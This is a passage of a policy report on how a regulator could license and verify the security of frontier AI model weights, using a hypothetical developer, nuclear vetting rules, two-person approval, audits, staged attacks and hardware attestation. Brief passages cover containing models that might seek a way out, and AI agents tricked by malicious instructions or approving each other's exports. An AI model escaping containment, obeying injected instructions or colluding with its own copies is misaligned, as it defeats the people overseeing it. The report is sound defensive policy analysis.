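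RAND's experts disagreed about this limit more than about most measures. Some thought it would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, since the limit suits a store of unreleased checkpoints very well but a busy customer-facing service badly.

OpenAI's recent changes suggest that a developer can isolate the training stage. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that after the Hugging Face incident it had cut its research clusters off from the internet and set its strongest models to look for ways out. It did this to contain its own models, not to stop thieves, but the change is evidence that a frontier developer thinks it can train without a live internet connection. How well this protects the weights depends on how employees reach the cluster and how finished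 models are transferred out of it.

A limit on outgoing data also does nothing about several other threats:

- An employee could carry out a terabyte on a drive that fits in a pocket.
- A training method a few lines long would leave in a fraction of a second.
- Distillers need only the answers that Tarn sends to its customers.
- An intruder could run the model inside Tarn's own data center, without removing the weights.
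- A saboteur could damage the model by sending data in. Thiergart thinks the incentive for sabotage will grow if rival countries' AI programs are close to each other.

### What stronger security would cost

Most public evidence about the cost of SL4 and SL5 is opinion. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates for the most disruptive measures. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access could slow down the development of new models. Thiergart went further, saying that the strict separation of teams common in secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, but none of these sources gave a price.

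Evidence about delay is also limited. RAND allows six to twelve months for its SL3 controls, but this is a design goal and doesn't show how long companies have taken. Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, but partly for alignment work, so the full delay can't be attributed to reaching a particular security level.

Slower research may cost more than guards and equipment. Suppose Tarn spends $4 billion a year on computers and researchers. If SL4 made their work 2 percent less productive, Tarn would lose $80 million worth of work a year. If it made them 10 percent less productive, the loss would be $400 million, twice the $200 million that the controls cost in the earlier example. A regulator would need to know which figure was closer to the truth, but there isn't enough published evidence to tell.

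Developers have a reason to exaggerate these costs, and security vendors have a reason to understate them. A regulator could get better evidence by paying two or three developers to try SL4 controls on one cluster each, then comparing how long similar experiments took before and after. It could publish the average slowdown without revealing how any company protects its weights.

The harm from weak security is also uncertain. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed in early December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A foreign intelligence service could obviously use a model with that ability. If several such services would spend heavily to steal it, spending even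 $400 million a year to keep them out might be reasonable.

### Choosing a standard that companies can meet

A license that required SL2 tomorrow would probably change nothing at Anthropic and OpenAI, while one that required SL4 would force both to stop whatever it covered. Requiring SL3 would be more useful now, since the leaders would have to finish reaching that level and weaker companies would have to catch up. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). But SL3 alone would leave foreign intelligence services, the attackers of greatest concern, able to steal the weights.

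Requiring a level of security that nobody can reach is sometimes justified. If a model could help kill millions of people and nobody could keep it from being stolen, Congress might reasonably decide that nobody should train it. Congress should then say openly that it is banning the model. If it presented the ban as a security standard, companies would spend money on an impossible target, and the agency would face constant pressure to pretend that someone had met it.

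If Congress wants development to continue while security improves, it could use phased deadlines, government-built facilities or temporary waivers.

| Approach | What Tarn could do in the meantime | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased deadlines | Train and sell models at SL3 while it builds SL4 | Tarn knows what to build and when | States may steal models before the deadline |
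| Government-built facilities | Train its most dangerous models at the site once it opens | The government supplies money and expertise | The site may take years to build, and officials decide who gets space |
| Temporary waivers | Continue specified work under extra restrictions | A late delivery or surprising test result need not stop everything | Repeated extensions could make the waiver permanent |

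A phased schedule should start with the slowest work. RAND advises companies that need to climb several levels quickly to find the advanced measures with long lead times and begin them while they finish the lower levels. For Tarn, the agency might set these deadlines:

1. Within 12 months, Tarn meets SL3 everywhere it stores weights.
2. After 18 months, every new data center that Tarn uses has isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data and chips that support confidential computing.
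3. After three years, Tarn meets SL4 wherever it keeps a model dangerous enough to need it.
4. The agency sets a date for SL5 only after someone has shown that a working system can meet it.

The second step matters because SL4 may require a different kind of data center. Designing the hardware into a new building would cost Tarn much less than rebuilding two years later. If the agency set only the final deadline, Tarn might fill several new buildings with equipment that could never meet SL4.

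Deadlines also need a penalty that the agency would be willing to use. If most developers were late in the third year, the agency would probably extend the deadline rather than close them. A lighter penalty would let Tarn keep selling its existing models but forbid it to train a more capable one until it caught up. The agency could also reward early work. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, once they reach a certain security level.

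A government-built site would be most useful for SL5. RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it, and Gekker and colleagues want public money for defenses that no company could justify commercially. A shared site would also spare each developer from designing its own. But the most capable models need enormous data centers, and Thiergart doubts engineers would move to the desert to work beside one. Even if the site secured training, Tarn would still have the harder task of serving customers from connected machines.

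The government could start smaller by funding the tamper-resistant module and letting its own hackers try to break it. If the module worked, Tarn and its competitors could install it in their own data centers. If it failed, the government would find out before requiring it in a license or spending billions on a building.

Waivers make sense for short, unexpected problems. Suppose a test shows that Tarn's new model needs SL4, and Tarn has only SL3. The agency could let Tarn offer the model to 20 software companies for 90 days so they can fix the flaws it finds in their software. In return, Tarn would stop training the model, delete spare checkpoints, keep the remaining copies in one data center and cut the number of employees with access to them from 300 to 10.

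Those conditions would reduce the risk without bringing Tarn up to SL4, so the waiver should expire automatically and never allow Tarn to train a more capable model. The agency should also publish how many waivers each company has received. If Tarn were on its fifth waiver, Congress could see that the agency was no longer enforcing SL4.

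## Who may have access to the weights

Under the 90-day waiver, Tarn Labs would cut the number of employees who can reach a model's weights from 300 to 10. Someone would have to choose those ten, decide how closely to check them, and ensure none of them could copy a file alone. Nuclear regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades, and an AI license could include some of their solutions.

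### What employees have taken from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had permission to read the more than 500 documents he took. According to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment, he pasted material from company files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. He had also taken senior roles at two Chinese technology companies without telling Google. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it seem he was at work. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026.

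Other employees have had purely commercial motives. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project to start his own company, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

None of these cases is known to have involved model weights, but the employees at Tarn who can copy a checkpoint are in the same position as Ding was. A background check when Google hired him could not have revealed thefts he had not yet committed. An alert manager might later have noticed his undisclosed jobs and his absences, so Tarn should keep checking people after it gives them access.

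### How nuclear sites decide whom to trust

Three sets of federal rules cover people who work with nuclear material, at nuclear power plants, and on nuclear weapons. They differ in who decides whether to grant access and how closely employees are monitored afterward.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access* applies to plants that hold a formula quantity of bomb-grade material. A plant must list every job in which a person could steal material or commit sabotage alone, with the help of someone less thoroughly vetted, or by directing or coercing others. The list includes all security guards, everyone who can reach the material without an escort, and managers who can change security procedures. People in these jobs need a "U" access authorization, which requires an investigation as thorough as the one for a Top Secret clearance. Anyone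 else who enters the protected area without an escort needs at least an "R" authorization, which is comparable to a Secret clearance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to grant each authorization. U authorizations normally last five years and R authorizations ten.

The same test would work well at Tarn. It would cover a researcher who can copy a checkpoint without help, an administrator who could give himself that ability, a security engineer who could switch off the alarms, and a vice president who could pressure a junior engineer into making the copy. A list of people who have opened the file would miss the last three.

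At a nuclear power plant, the operating company decides who gets access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires the company to check each applicant's identity, three years of employment history, credit history, criminal record, and references from people outside the family. A psychologist or psychiatrist also assesses each applicant. The rule covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely. Network administrators get new criminal and credit checks at least every three years, compared with every five for most other staff. At least every 31 days, a manager must update and reapprove the list of people allowed into the plant's most sensitive areas, keeping only those who still need to go in.

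Between these checks, the plant relies on behavioral observation. Employees learn to recognize worrying behavior in colleagues, pass an exam on it, and take a refresher about once a year. They must report their concerns and their own arrests. If the official in charge finds reason to doubt someone, that person loses access while the official investigates. According to the NRC's *access authorization*, the commission tightened its control over plant access after the attacks of September 2001.

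The strictest of the three is the Energy Department's program for people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large amounts of bomb-grade material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires them to hold a "Q" authorization, the department's equivalent of Top Secret, and to be recertified every year. For recertification, a supervisor reviews their behavior, a doctor examines them, a manager evaluates the results, and a security specialist reviews their file. They also take random drug and alcohol tests, and have two hours to report for each one. Anyone who has been sick for five working days in a row must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

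Most of this would be excessive for Tarn, because the program is meant to prevent accidents as well as theft, and a drunk engineer who mishandles a checkpoint cannot cause an explosion. But one of the program's less conspicuous rules is very useful. Before adding a job to the program, a manager must consider whether another control would make that unnecessary, and use that control if practicable. Tarn should likewise take access away from people who do not need it before it investigates their finances.

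### How two-person rules work

At a physical vault, a two-person rule can be as simple as two locks and two people who each hold one key. Both people have to stay in sight of each other and understand the work well enough to notice and stop anything the other does wrong, such as a theft that looks like a routine transfer.

Suppose a Tarn engineer wants to copy a checkpoint to another data center. She submits a request with the file, the destination and her reason. The software blocks the copy until a second authorized person approves it from a separate account, using his own hardware security key. His approval covers only that file and destination, and it expires after an hour.

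Tarn can also split the key that decrypts the weights among several employees. The key is the number at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each employee gets one point on the line. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Any two points fix the line and therefore the key. If Tarn uses a curve that takes three points to fix, it can give five employees a point each and require any three of them to cooperate. Tarn could then still decrypt the weights if two employees lost their points. The employees should combine their points inside a tamper-resistant device, because if they used an ordinary laptop, whoever controlled it would have the whole key.

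Two-person approval fails in predictable ways. An administrator who can edit the approval software can bypass it, so changes to that software also need two people's approval. One person may control two accounts, or a busy approver may click "yes" without reading. If 300 researchers each made one request a day and each request took ten minutes to check, Tarn would need 250 hours of checking a week, or more than six full-time employees. It would be better to require approval only for the few actions that could release the weights.

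### What happened at the NSA

The best-documented attempt to introduce a two-person rule across a large computer network came after Edward Snowden's leak. Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, by the Defense Department's count. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, promised a two-person rule for administrators. The agency began 40 security projects and later told Congress that it had completed 34 of them by June 2015.

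The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives. The NSA had fully carried out two and partly carried out another two, including the two-person rule. It had not effectively carried out the other three. The declassified report is heavily redacted, but the two-person rule it describes controlled entry to data centers and machine rooms. Such a rule does little to stop an administrator from copying files at his desk. A separate two-stage identity check covered administrators' logins, but the agency had not extended it to all its high-risk users.

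The rule also had gaps inside the rooms. The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. An employee who had entered properly with a colleague could open a rack without anyone else's key.

The agency had also promised to reduce the number of people with privileged access, meaning more power over its systems than ordinary work requires. It did not know how many there were when it started. It took these privileges away from some users and made them reapply, but the total then rose steadily. The same thing happened with employees allowed to move data on removable drives. The agency had reported both reductions as complete.

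The inspector general concluded that the NSA's actions "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats", according to Government Executive (2017). The agency replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nobody could eliminate the risk. The auditors agreed that it had reduced some of the risk. Two years later, the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency had still not carried out plans for multi-person access to data centers and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

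The auditors did not choose their four sites at random, so the findings may not describe the whole agency. Still, an agency that specializes in secrets had not finished the job three years after its worst leak. If the license only told Tarn to "adopt a two-person rule", Tarn could comply by posting a second guard at the data center door, while three hundred people could still copy checkpoints over the network. The license should name the actions that need two people. It should also set a maximum number of people with access, because a promise to reduce the number is hard to verify if nobody knows the starting figure.

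### How much fewer people and a second approval help

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by a bribe, a threat, a grudge or a stolen password. This figure is invented to show how quickly small risks add up. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People who can copy the weights | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that two or more are compromised |
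|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9.0% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

If anyone with access can copy the weights alone, the middle column shows Tarn's yearly risk. Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 reduces that risk from 39 percent to 4.9 percent. If every copy requires two people, a thief needs two compromised employees, and the last column applies. Making both changes reduces the risk to 0.12 percent, or about one in 850.

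Tarn can reduce the risk further by separating the jobs. Suppose 45 of the 50 can request a copy and the other five can approve one. A thief now needs someone from each group, and the chance of getting both is about 0.02 percent.

In practice, people's risks are linked. A single fraudulent email can fool a whole team, and a spy who recruits one employee may be introduced to another. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred, a foreign intelligence service targets Tarn's team of 50, and each member then has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. In other years the risk per person is about 0.05 percent, which keeps the long-run average at 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one person is compromised falls to 3.4 percent, because compromises are concentrated in a few bad years. But the chance of two or more rises to about 0.75 percent, six times the earlier figure.

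A two-person rule therefore protects Tarn much less than the simple calculation suggests, though still more than no rule. Tarn can make the risks less connected by choosing approvers from a different team, with different managers and different computers. If a manager can order a subordinate to approve, one compromised person is enough to defeat the rule. Tarn should also assign the approver automatically, so that a thief can't pick a friend. Ding's colleague was willing to scan a badge for him, and might have approved a file transfer too.

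### Rules for the weights

Most of Tarn's researchers need to use the weights but don't need a copy, so they could work through the kind of copy-resistant interface that RAND includes in SL3. A license could then set different rules for using the weights and for having a copy.

| Power | Who might have it at Tarn | Vetting | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model and see its answers | All staff and customers | Ordinary account checks | No |
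| Run experiments without copying the weights | 300 researchers | Background check | Only for code that could get around the interface |
| Read or copy the raw weights | 45 engineers | Full investigation and yearly review | Always |
| Approve an export to another site | Five people outside the research teams | Full investigation and yearly review | Never the person who made the request |
| Hold part of the decryption key | Five people with no other role in the table's last four rows | Full investigation and yearly review | Any three must cooperate |
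| Change the access software or delete logs | A few administrators | Full investigation and yearly review | Always |

The administrators in the last row need as much scrutiny as the engineers, since they could undo every other rule. Tarn should also reapprove the list of people with these powers every month, as a power plant does, because engineers who change projects tend to keep access they no longer use.

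Some research will not fit this arrangement. A scientist who studies how a model works may need to examine a large share of the weights, and the designers of an interface cannot anticipate everything she will want to see. She could do that work on a supervised machine inside the cluster, which is inconvenient but does not give her a copy to take home.

### Foreign-born researchers

Suppose, as before, that 120 of the 300 employees with access are foreign nationals. If the license required a Top Secret clearance, which the government normally gives only to citizens, it would exclude all 120 from any work that needed one. The June 2026 export letter briefly had a similar effect at Anthropic. Some of the 120 might take their knowledge of Tarn's methods to a foreign competitor.

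The power plant rule shows that citizenship need not be the test for access. Supporters of a citizenship rule have a reasonable concern, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's parents or siblings in his home country, where American investigators may not be able to check his past. The power plant rule lets foreign nationals apply, but the company must verify their immigration status and, if they lack seven years of American credit history, document its attempts to get equivalent information from abroad.

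A citizenship rule would also miss an employee who steals for an American rival or his own company. Limiting how many people have access and requiring a second person's approval work against any thief, so Tarn should rely on these measures first. It can then consider an individual's circumstances, such as an undisclosed job with a foreign company, without treating place of birth as evidence.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination by citizenship status. Both make exceptions for certain security or citizenship requirements imposed by law. If Tarn barred Chinese-born Americans from accessing the weights on its own initiative, it would probably lose in court. If Congress wants to reserve some jobs for citizens, it should name them in the law so that companies do not have to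 guess and exclude more people than necessary.

### Clearance delays and lost productivity

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, so a new engineer could miss an entire training run while waiting for one. Tarn could avoid much of the wait by using the power plant model, in which the company collects information about the applicant and decides whether to grant access. But a private company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with foreign spies. The license could reserve government investigations for the 50 or so people who can copy or export weights, and let Tarn vet the other researchers.

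The nuclear rules also offer a way to shorten the wait for these 50. A person who already has an R authorization can start a job that requires a U while the NRC processes the application. At Tarn, someone with a completed lower-level check could do the work under supervision until the full investigation ended.

The investigations themselves are cheap. The NRC charges the price of the investigation plus 90.2 percent of that price for its own processing. If an investigation cost $5,000, the total would be $9,510 per person, or about $476,000 for 50 people. That is about 0.2 percent of the $200 million a year that the controls cost in the earlier example.

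Slower research is a more serious drawback, and it is the main reason RAND's experts disagreed about limiting access to a few dozen people. RAND writes that better interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity, and the table shows why. If Tarn's 45 engineers each requested two copies a week, each of the five approvers would spend about three hours a week checking them. The 300 researchers would lose time mainly when the interface could not do what they needed, so the delay depends on how well Tarn designs it. A license should give Tarn time to build the interface before the old access ends.

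### Whistleblowers

Suppose a security engineer complains to her manager about the unsupervised research cluster. The manager reports that she is under unusual stress, is hostile to authority and ignores instructions. All three are on the Human Reliability Program's list of warning signs, and the program resolves any doubt against the employee. A manager could use such a rule to remove an employee for raising a security concern.

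The damage could follow her to other companies. If one nuclear power plant denies a person access, other plants cannot let that person into their protected areas, even with an escort, until he or she repeats the full initial process. Sharing information this way would help AI companies avoid hiring a known thief, but it could also let one vindictive report keep an employee out of the whole industry, and other employees who noticed would keep quiet.

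The nuclear rules give workers some protections. Under the Human Reliability Program, temporarily removing a worker does not count as finding her unfit and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay. She must get written notice within five business days. A power plant must tell a person why it denied her access, let her respond, and provide an impartial internal review, although she has no access until the review ends.

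Tarn's engineer should be able to appeal to someone outside the company, because an internal reviewer and the manager both work for it. The standard for access to special nuclear material is also fairer than resolving every doubt against her, because it requires sufficient grounds for a reasonable belief that the damaging information is true and lets her rebut that information. The license could also require Tarn to notify the agency whenever it removes access from someone who has recently reported a danger. Tarn could still suspend her access immediately if it had good evidence that she was copying files, since she does not need the weights to make her complaint.

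### AI agents with internal access

The same questions apply to AI agents that write code and run experiments inside a company. The power plant rule covers people who can act electronically from anywhere, but it assumes that a person controls each account. An agent that works through an engineer's account can do everything she can, and an outsider who tricks the agent with a malicious instruction may get the same powers.

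Employee vetting does not work for AI agents, because an agent has no employment history and a test of its behavior may miss the one situation in which it fails. The two-person rule can still apply to agents, but it needs to change because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. A trick that fools the copy requesting an export may also fool the copy approving it. Even two different models may share weaknesses if their developers trained them in similar ways.

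Tarn should therefore give each agent its own account, with narrower powers than the engineer it works for, and let only people approve exports or hold parts of the decryption key. The person approving an export should look at the actual file and destination, because someone who reads only the agent's summary is relying on the agent they are supposed to check.

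## How an agency could verify compliance

Suppose Tarn Labs tells the agency that only 45 engineers can copy its model weights and that a second person approves every copy. The agency could accept Tarn's word, require a private audit, send its own inspectors, have experts try to steal a file, or require Tarn's computers to produce records that are hard to fake.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
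|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Gaps that Tarn knows about and admits | Anything Tarn hides or has not noticed |
| Third-party audit | Missing controls, poor records, general neglect | One serious gap outside the auditor's sample |
| Government inspection, including resident examiners | The same, plus changes between audits | Problems that inspectors have grown used to or don't understand |
| Staged attack | A working route to the weights, and whether anyone notices its use | Other routes, and anything beyond the testers' skill |
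| Proof from hardware or logs | Unapproved software, and records that someone has altered | Copies on other machines, and actions that no computer recorded |

### When defense contractors grade themselves

Defense contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. For years the Defense Department relied mostly on contractors' own statements that they complied. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), the department's inspector general began an audit after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents in just over three years. The inspector general selected 26 of those contractors, but only nine had contracts that the auditors could evaluate.

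The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists problems at the nine companies it audited with passwords, multifactor login, software flaws and data on removable drives. Some of these problems involved basic SL1 measures. MeriTalk reported that the department also had no process for checking whether contractors complied.

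That year the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), meant to replace self-attestation with outside checks for companies holding more sensitive information. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department of Defense's final rule, lets a company pass conditionally with a score of 80 percent if its gaps are of a permitted kind and it fixes them within 180 days. The department expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need a private assessment, and forecast 7,512 assessments over the first four years. When the rule was published, the department's own assessors had examined only 357 companies and other entities.

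CMMC entered contracts on 10 November 2025, under a rule the Department of Defense (2025) published that September. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment, and private certification was due to start in a second phase a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now uses the name Department of War, suspended the second phase, saying that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). In a companion memo, it told contracting officers to remove requirements for both private and government certification from solicitations (Byte Back, 2026). The pause was still in place on 18 November, when the head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee that preparing for and passing an assessment would cost the company just under $200,000 (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix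 CMMC Data Marking*).

For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy. The department paused outside checks before they became widespread, so the pause doesn't show that they failed. The cost argument is also weaker for frontier AI, because a $200,000 bill could ruin a five-person company but Tarn earns that much in about 18 minutes.

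Under the False Claims Act, the Justice Department can sue a contractor that bills the government while knowingly breaking the security terms of its contract, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share of the money. The department reached nine cybersecurity settlements totaling $52 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *DOJ’s 2025 FCA Statistics*. In one, the contractor had a score of −142, which is possible because missing controls subtract different numbers of points. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reported that the contractor waited nearly a year to correct the record, and did so only after a federal subpoena.

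In a larger case, on 3 November 2026, ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments between 2018 and 2024. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government did not allege that anyone had broken in. Other settlements are much smaller. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 over controls it had allegedly lacked for almost four years, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Justice Department (2026) notes that the LOGZONE claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

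These cases give contractors a reason to be honest, but they come too late to protect a model. A thief could copy Tarn's weights in days, while the alleged failures at ILC went on for years. The False Claims Act also requires a claim for government money. If Tarn sold only to private customers and lied on its license application, prosecutors would have to use other laws against false statements. A licensing law should therefore include its own civil penalty for false security reports and a reward for employees who expose them.

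### What an audit sample can find

An auditor collects evidence so that the agency doesn't have to take Tarn's word, but may not have time to test every control. Suppose the license requires 400 controls, 20 of them are failing, and the auditor tests 30 at random. The chance that the first one works is 380 in 400. If it does, the chance that the second works is 379 in 399, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives about 0.20, the chance that all 30 work, so the auditor has about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

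Suppose that 399 of Tarn's 400 controls work and one doesn't. The failure is a forgotten administrator account that can switch off two-person approval, which lets anyone with its password copy the weights. The auditor has only a 7.5 percent chance of testing that control. If Tarn never fixed it, ten yearly audits with fresh samples would have a 54 percent chance of finding it. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it in a single audit, the auditor would have to test 380 controls.

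The second version of Tarn may be easier to steal from than the first, even though it is less careless and would get an excellent score, with 99.75 percent of its controls working. CMMC partly avoids this problem by listing requirements that a company must meet regardless of its score, and an AI license should do the same. For example, a company should not pass if there is a way around its two-person approval, however high its score.

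The auditor can also test every control that stands directly between an intruder and the weights, and sample the rest. If the forgotten account affects one of 40 such controls, the auditor will examine that control. But intruders often combine several weaknesses, none of which looks serious alone, so even a careful list of the controls to test in full can leave out one that matters.

Audits also go out of date. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. For example, if a manager at Tarn loosened access to the research cluster between yearly audits, the change could go undetected for months.

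### Inspectors who stay on site

A resident examiner could notice the change within days. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, where they can walk around, watch staff work and read maintenance records. The 2026 plan, which has no named author, would put federal examiners inside AI developers in much the same way. Each Monday, an examiner at Tarn could check the current list of people with access and ask why it had grown.

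Inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. NRC staff had seen signs of the leak but had not understood how serious they were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later concluded that the NRC should have identified the problem.

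The Energy Department had a similar failure at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores bomb-grade uranium. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the storage building. They painted slogans on it and hit it with hammers. A camera that could have shown them had been broken for about six months, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

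Before the break-in, federal officials had given good ratings to the contractors that ran and guarded Y-12. The site had expensive defenses and federal staff, but nobody had made sure that the cameras worked. The department's inspector general found that the officials had relied too heavily on the contractors' assessments of themselves.

A resident examiner at Tarn would therefore need to test the security controls herself. She could request a copy of a harmless file without getting a second approval and see whether the system blocked the request. The agency should also reassign her to another company after a few years, before she starts to see Tarn's staff as colleagues.

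### Staged attacks

Federal law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to test the guards at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years with a force-on-force exercise. A trained team carrying laser training weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, and the guards try to stop them. If the attackers reach a complete set of targets, the inspectors know that the defenses can fail even if every fence and alarm meets the rules.

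In the NRC's exercises during the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the nuclear plants, even though the plants had advance notice. Since the commission revised the program in 2004, plants have defeated the attackers in the large majority of exercises. Security has improved since September 2001, but plants can also prepare their guards more easily when they know roughly when an attack will come. At Y-12 in 2003, some guards saw the attack plans before an exercise, and the Energy Department's inspector general called the results unreliable.

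Banks are a closer precedent for Tarn, because their attackers also work over networks and try to go unnoticed. In 2014, the Bank of England started CBEST, a program of threat-led penetration tests. Specialists first study which criminals or governments are likely to attack a particular bank and what methods they use. Testers then use those methods against the bank's live systems. The Bank of England's published findings have repeatedly included basic weaknesses, such as poor control of passwords and access.

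The European Union made such tests compulsory for its most important financial companies in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025. Each company the authorities select must have a test at least every three years, and the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the company knows about the test, so it also measures whether the security staff notice the attack. Afterward the attackers and defenders review the attack together. The authority then certifies that the company carried out the test properly, not that it is secure.

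Tarn could run this kind of test with a worthless 2-terabyte file, stored and guarded exactly like the weights. The testers succeed if they get the file out of the building or out of the network. They would look for a way in rather than check a random sample of controls, so they might find the forgotten administrator account in their second week and stop without noticing that 19 other controls were broken. An audit is better at revealing that general neglect, so Tarn needs both.

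A successful test attack proves that there is a hole, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. Suppose the agency believes there is a 50 percent chance that Tarn has a hole a criminal gang could use, and that its testers would find such a hole 80 percent of the time. If they fail, the chance that the hole exists falls to about 17 percent, which is useful evidence about whether a criminal gang could break in.

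Suppose the agency thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a developer's security has a hole that a foreign intelligence service could use, because the leading developers are reportedly no better than SL3. The same testers would find such a hole only 10 percent of the time, since it might depend on a software flaw that only the foreign service knows about. If they find nothing, the chance that the hole exists falls only from 90 percent to 89 percent, so a license that counted this test as proof of SL4 would be badly misleading.

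The agency can't easily hire testers as strong as the attackers. An SL4 attacker may have 100 specialists working for a year, so testing five developers at full strength would take 500 years of specialist work. The European bank tests partly solve this problem by providing help to testers who get stuck. At Tarn, the agency could give testers an engineer's password, or a server on which it has placed hostile software. They would then test what happens after a state has broken in, without needing a state's resources themselves.

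### Proof from hardware and logs

The agency could use hardware attestation to check what software Tarn's computers are running without sending an inspector. Before a protected chip starts work, it computes a fingerprint of its software. The agency's server sends the chip a random number. The chip combines that number with the fingerprint and signs both with a secret key stored in its circuits. The agency checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. The random number prevents Tarn from replaying an old response.

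If engineers at Tarn replaced the approved software with a version that allowed unsupervised copying, the fingerprint would change, and the agency could find out within minutes. Attestation would not reveal a flaw in the approved software itself, because the fingerprint would stay the same. It also would not detect a checkpoint on an old server that never reports to the agency, so an inspector would still have to search for stray copies.

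The method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a computer and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key can forge proof that a computer is running approved software. Tarn would have the physical access it needed because it owns its computers.

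Scher and Thiergart also describe a stronger design, in which a separate tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip compares the contents of the chip's memory with what the developer says the chip is doing. They add that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that is not ready. At Tarn, inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the machines that hold weights and check the seals each month.

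Logs need protection too, because an administrator who copies the weights may also delete the record. Tarn can make deletion obvious by including in each log entry a fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry then changes every fingerprint that follows. If Tarn sends the agency the latest fingerprint every hour, the agency can detect later changes to earlier entries. But this protects only the entries that the system makes, so the fingerprints will still match if an engineer photographs a screen or copies the weights through an unlogged connection.

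Employees can often fill these gaps. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, because they can reveal many kinds of violation. An engineer may know that her team routinely shares an approver's security key, even though the logs show two people approving every copy.

### Who should inspect, and who checks the inspectors

An ordinary security auditor can confirm that Tarn has multifactor login but may not know whether a research tool lets its users read raw weights from a chip's memory. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities in AI security, protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, and standards for the most demanding staged attacks came second in cost-effectiveness. An agency that started inspections now would have to develop some of its methods as it went.

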